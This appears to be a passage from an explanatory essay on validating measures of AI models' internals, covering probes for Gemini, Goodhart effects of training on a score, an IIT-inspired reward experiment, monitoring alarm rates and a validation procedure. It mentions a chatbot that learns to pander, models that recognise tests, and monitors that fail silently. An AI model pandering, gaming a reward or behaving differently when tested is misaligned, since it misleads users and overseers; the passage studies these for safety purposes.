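For a language model, new cases can differ from the test cases in length, topic, format or model size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes in Google's Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing types of probe performed poorly when the inputs changed from short to long. Good results on varied inputs required both a suitable probe design and varied training data.

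Test cases can also fit two explanations equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training examples mention no female doctors and no men other than doctors. A neuron active for doctors and a neuron active for men would then be active on the same sentences. The difference matters because only the neuron for doctors would suggest that the model assumes doctors are men. More sentences of the same kind would not show which of the two a given neuron is, but one sentence about a male nurse might.

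### Selecting and training on a score

Even a sound measure exaggerates when people use it to pick out extreme cases. Let T be the target and M the measure, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = rM + √(1 − r²) · E

where E is noise unrelated to M. Cases that score exactly 3 on the measure therefore average only 3r on the target:

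| Correlation r | Average target when the measure is 3 | Chance that the target is also above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 25% |

A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety score should expect it to be less safe than its score suggests. Scoring it again with a new random seed corrects only for the part of the error that changes with the seed.

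If the errors are not normally distributed, the measure can be much less reliable at the extremes. Suppose the correlation is 0.7, but one case in 1,000 has a fault that adds 10 to its score. The correlation falls only to 0.67, but more than 40% of the scores above 3 now come from faulty cases, as do nearly all scores above 5.

Training a model to score well can do more harm than selecting models by their scores, because training can change the relation between the measure and the target. Suppose a score is the sum of the target and the brevity of the model's answers. One setting in the network controls the target and another controls brevity, and a small change to the brevity setting affects the score ten times as much as an equal change to the target setting. Standard training moves each setting in proportion to its effect on the score. The brevity setting therefore moves ten times as far,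 with ten times the effect per unit of movement, so brevity accounts for about 99% of the improvement in the score. If shorter answers also lowered the target, the score could rise while the target fell.

This problem is often called Goodhart's law. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because its developers trained it to say what users approve of. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the risks of "Goodharting" in its evidence about training.

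### A language model rewarded for a score inspired by Φ

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a reward derived from integrated information theory in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*. For each token in an answer, they took the list of numbers that represents it in the model, adjusted the list using the prompt, and compressed it to between three and six numbers. They replaced each number with 1 if it was above the average and 0 if it was not. This turned each token into a state of a few on/off units and each pair of consecutive tokens into a transition. They calculated a transition probability matrix from how often each transition occurred.

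Φ could be calculated for only three units. In preliminary runs on school mathematics problems, most models rewarded for this Φ gave shorter answers, but a model rewarded only for correctness shortened its answers even more.

The main experiment therefore used a simpler quantity from the theory called intrinsic information. For a transition from the current state to the next, it is

p × log(p/q)

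where p is the probability of the next state given the current one, and q is the average probability of that next state over all current states. The reward added this to a matching term for the previous state. Unlike Φ, intrinsic information doesn't involve cutting the system into parts, so it doesn't measure integration. Two unconnected lamps that never change would score 2 bits in each direction, the maximum for two on/off units.

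Akbari and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on this reward combined with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult science questions (GPQA), among other tasks:

| Reward | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Tokens, GPQA | Accuracy, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2,831 | 89% | 5,753 | 17% |
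| Correct answers only | 2,930 | 90% | 5,172 | 40% |
| Correct answers and intrinsic information, 4 units | 2,248 | 89% | 3,988 | 23% |
| Correct answers and intrinsic information, 5 units | 2,059 | 89% | 4,846 | 23% |

Answers were up to 31% shorter than the original model's, and the model's word choice became more predictable. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely fell. On GPQA, training with the new reward worked better than no further training but much worse than rewarding correct answers alone.

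Akbari and colleagues did not compare Φ before and after training, so the experiment does not show whether or how it changed. They could have checked this on three units, since they had already calculated Φ at that size in the preliminary runs. But even a rise in that value would describe a summary of the text rather than the model. The table includes only the latest token, while the next token depends on all the preceding text.

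The score can also rise because there is too little text to fill the table. Five units have 32 states. If a state occurs only once in the text, the table gives its one observed successor a probability of 1, even if that successor occurred by chance. If no other state leads to the same successor, the transition gets the maximum score of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. More text would probably reveal other successors and lower the score.

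The preliminary results fit the sparse-data explanation. When each answer had its own table, answers became about 60% shorter and accuracy fell. Answers became over 30% shorter when all the answers to one prompt shared a table, and 5% longer when a whole batch shared one. However, sparse data can be only part of the explanation, because the reward adds up the scores of all the tokens, which should favour longer answers. Akbari and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to stronger cause–effect links between tokens.

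### Different decisions need different kinds of tracking

A moderately accurate measure can be enough to compare groups of models or runs, because random errors largely cancel in an average. Suppose the target's average differs between two groups by 0.2 standard deviations, and the measure has a correlation of 0.7 with the target. The measured averages should differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. With 1,000 runs in each group, that is about three times the standard error, so the difference would be clear. But the measure would be almost useless for deciding which of two individual runs came from which group.

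Averaging over more runs does not remove errors that affect a whole group. For example, if one model writes longer answers than another, its average Lempel–Ziv complexity may be higher for that reason alone.

Ruling out a risk requires a measure that rarely gives a low score when the target is high. False alarms matter less, and the measure need not rank the high cases correctly. An upper bound on the target is ideal, but a measure whose low scores reliably mean low Φ could also work. Any claim that a risk is absent must cover only what was searched. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting, for example, that no deception circuit turned up among the parts of a model with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate each part's influence on behaviour.

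An alarm on a single run is the hardest case, because most runs are harmless. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs, of which 1% are dangerous. Its measure catches 90% of the dangerous runs and gives a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. Stopping every run that sets off an alarm would stop more than five harmless runs for each dangerous one. If only one run in 10,000 were dangerous, about one alarm in 550 would be real. At the original rate of 1%, a run that sets off no alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. But the measure still misses ten dangerous runs, which may be too many if a single one could cause a disaster.

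To make half of the alarms real without missing more dangerous runs, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. It could also run a second check on the 585 alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, it leaves 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77% are real. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second removes no false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that combining probes with a second language model prompted to classify requests gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

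The error rates are also uncertain. If a measure detects 18 of 20 dangerous test runs, its observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

### A validation procedure

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals can count as an evaluation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Barez and colleagues propose a protocol for comparing each method with simple alternatives and reporting its failures as well as its successes. The following procedure builds on both and on the failures described in earlier sections. The order of the steps matters because a failure at one can make later ones pointless.

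1. Define the target, which Joshi and colleagues call the "estimand". This step catches undefined targets and ambiguous ones such as "integrated information". It also catches mismatched ones, as when someone uses a probe's accuracy to predict what will happen if they change the activations.

2. State which kind of tracking the decision requires (value, rank, side of a threshold or direction of change) before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to use a strong overall correlation to justify a decision that requires something else.

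3. Test the measure where the answer is known, leaving out trivial cases and analysing each size separately. This catches measures that can tell zero from non-zero, or large from small, but cannot do the harder job.

4. Vary the choices that should not matter. Barez and colleagues suggest dividing the difference between the highest and lowest results by their average. If three equally reasonable settings give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, this is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Any smaller difference between two models could then come from the choice of setting.

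5. Add positive controls, nulls and a simple competing measure. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy language technology, describes probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning in a model's activations but were responding to the format of the tasks. Tasks with the same format but different reasoning would expose this. A simple competitor shows whether the more complicated measure adds anything.

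6. Intervene on the target and check that the measure moves in the right direction, then change something irrelevant and check that it stays still. This catches measures that rank systems correctly but respond wrongly to a change. If the claim is that certain components cause a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend removing them and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random components. Suppose removing them reduces accuracy from 80% to 20%. That is strong evidence if removing random ones reduces it only to 70%, but weak evidence if random ones reduce it to 25%.

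7. Choose the alarm threshold on one set of cases and estimate the error rates on another, then apply those rates to the proportion of dangerous runs expected in practice. This catches thresholds that fit only the cases used to choose them. It also shows how many of the alarms will be false.

8. Repeat the tests whenever the model, its inputs or its training changes. Barez and colleagues warn that these tools can fail silently, since a monitor that no longer works may simply stop giving alarms. If developers have used the score for training or selection, the new tests need cases and evidence that played no part in it.

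### When no better measure exists

Few measures could pass all eight steps today, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that behavioural tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It would be a double standard to reject an internal measure as imperfect and then rely on an equally imperfect behavioural test.

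Validation also takes time and money. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that testing a method against all five of their criteria could be too expensive for large studies. Training one kind of replacement model for a language model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. *Singapore Consensus 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early on a risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk.

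These are good reasons to use imperfect measures, but not to trust them as much as validated ones. In the monitoring example, a run without an alarm has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous if the measure works as described. If the alarms are unrelated to danger, the chance is still 1%. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the chance is about 0.55%. The unvalidated measure therefore lowers the estimated risk by only about half, while a validated one lowers it by about nine-tenths.

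How much validation a measure needs can therefore depend on what its score is used to decide. If an alarm only prompts someone to read a transcript, a poor measure mainly wastes that person's time. If a low score allows a company to remove another safeguard, a poor measure can leave it worse off than having no measure. Barez and colleagues similarly support deployment based on "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", with exceptions for high-stakes uses, and recommend combining internal measures with other safeguards.

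Defining the target takes almost no work, and a positive control or a comparison with random directions may take less work than the original measurement. Finding enough realistic cases with known answers takes the most work. The same requirement applies to behavioural tests, because a model's good behaviour in a test is also a proxy for how it will behave elsewhere.

Developers already use internal evidence as one source among several. In a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic calls its interpretability investigations "exploratory". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that, by October 2026, such evidence appeared in all of the company's recent system cards, the documents that describe new models and their tests. Anthropic had also tested its arguments that its models are safe on models deliberately built with problems, though less extensively than it had planned.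 The roadmap does not specify how accurate an interpretability method must be before its results count.

The roadmap also describes a check of training data that Anthropic no longer runs routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a check that takes resources and adds nothing is reasonable, but finding nothing is informative only if the check would have caught a problem planted to test it.

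*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), another version of the same statement, says it is unclear how far new interpretability techniques can compete with simple baselines. It also leaves open whether research on understanding AI behaviour will mature enough to meet the needs of verification. Until these questions are resolved, a low score on a measure of a model's internals can support a decision to release the model, but the other evidence must be strong enough to justify release on its own.
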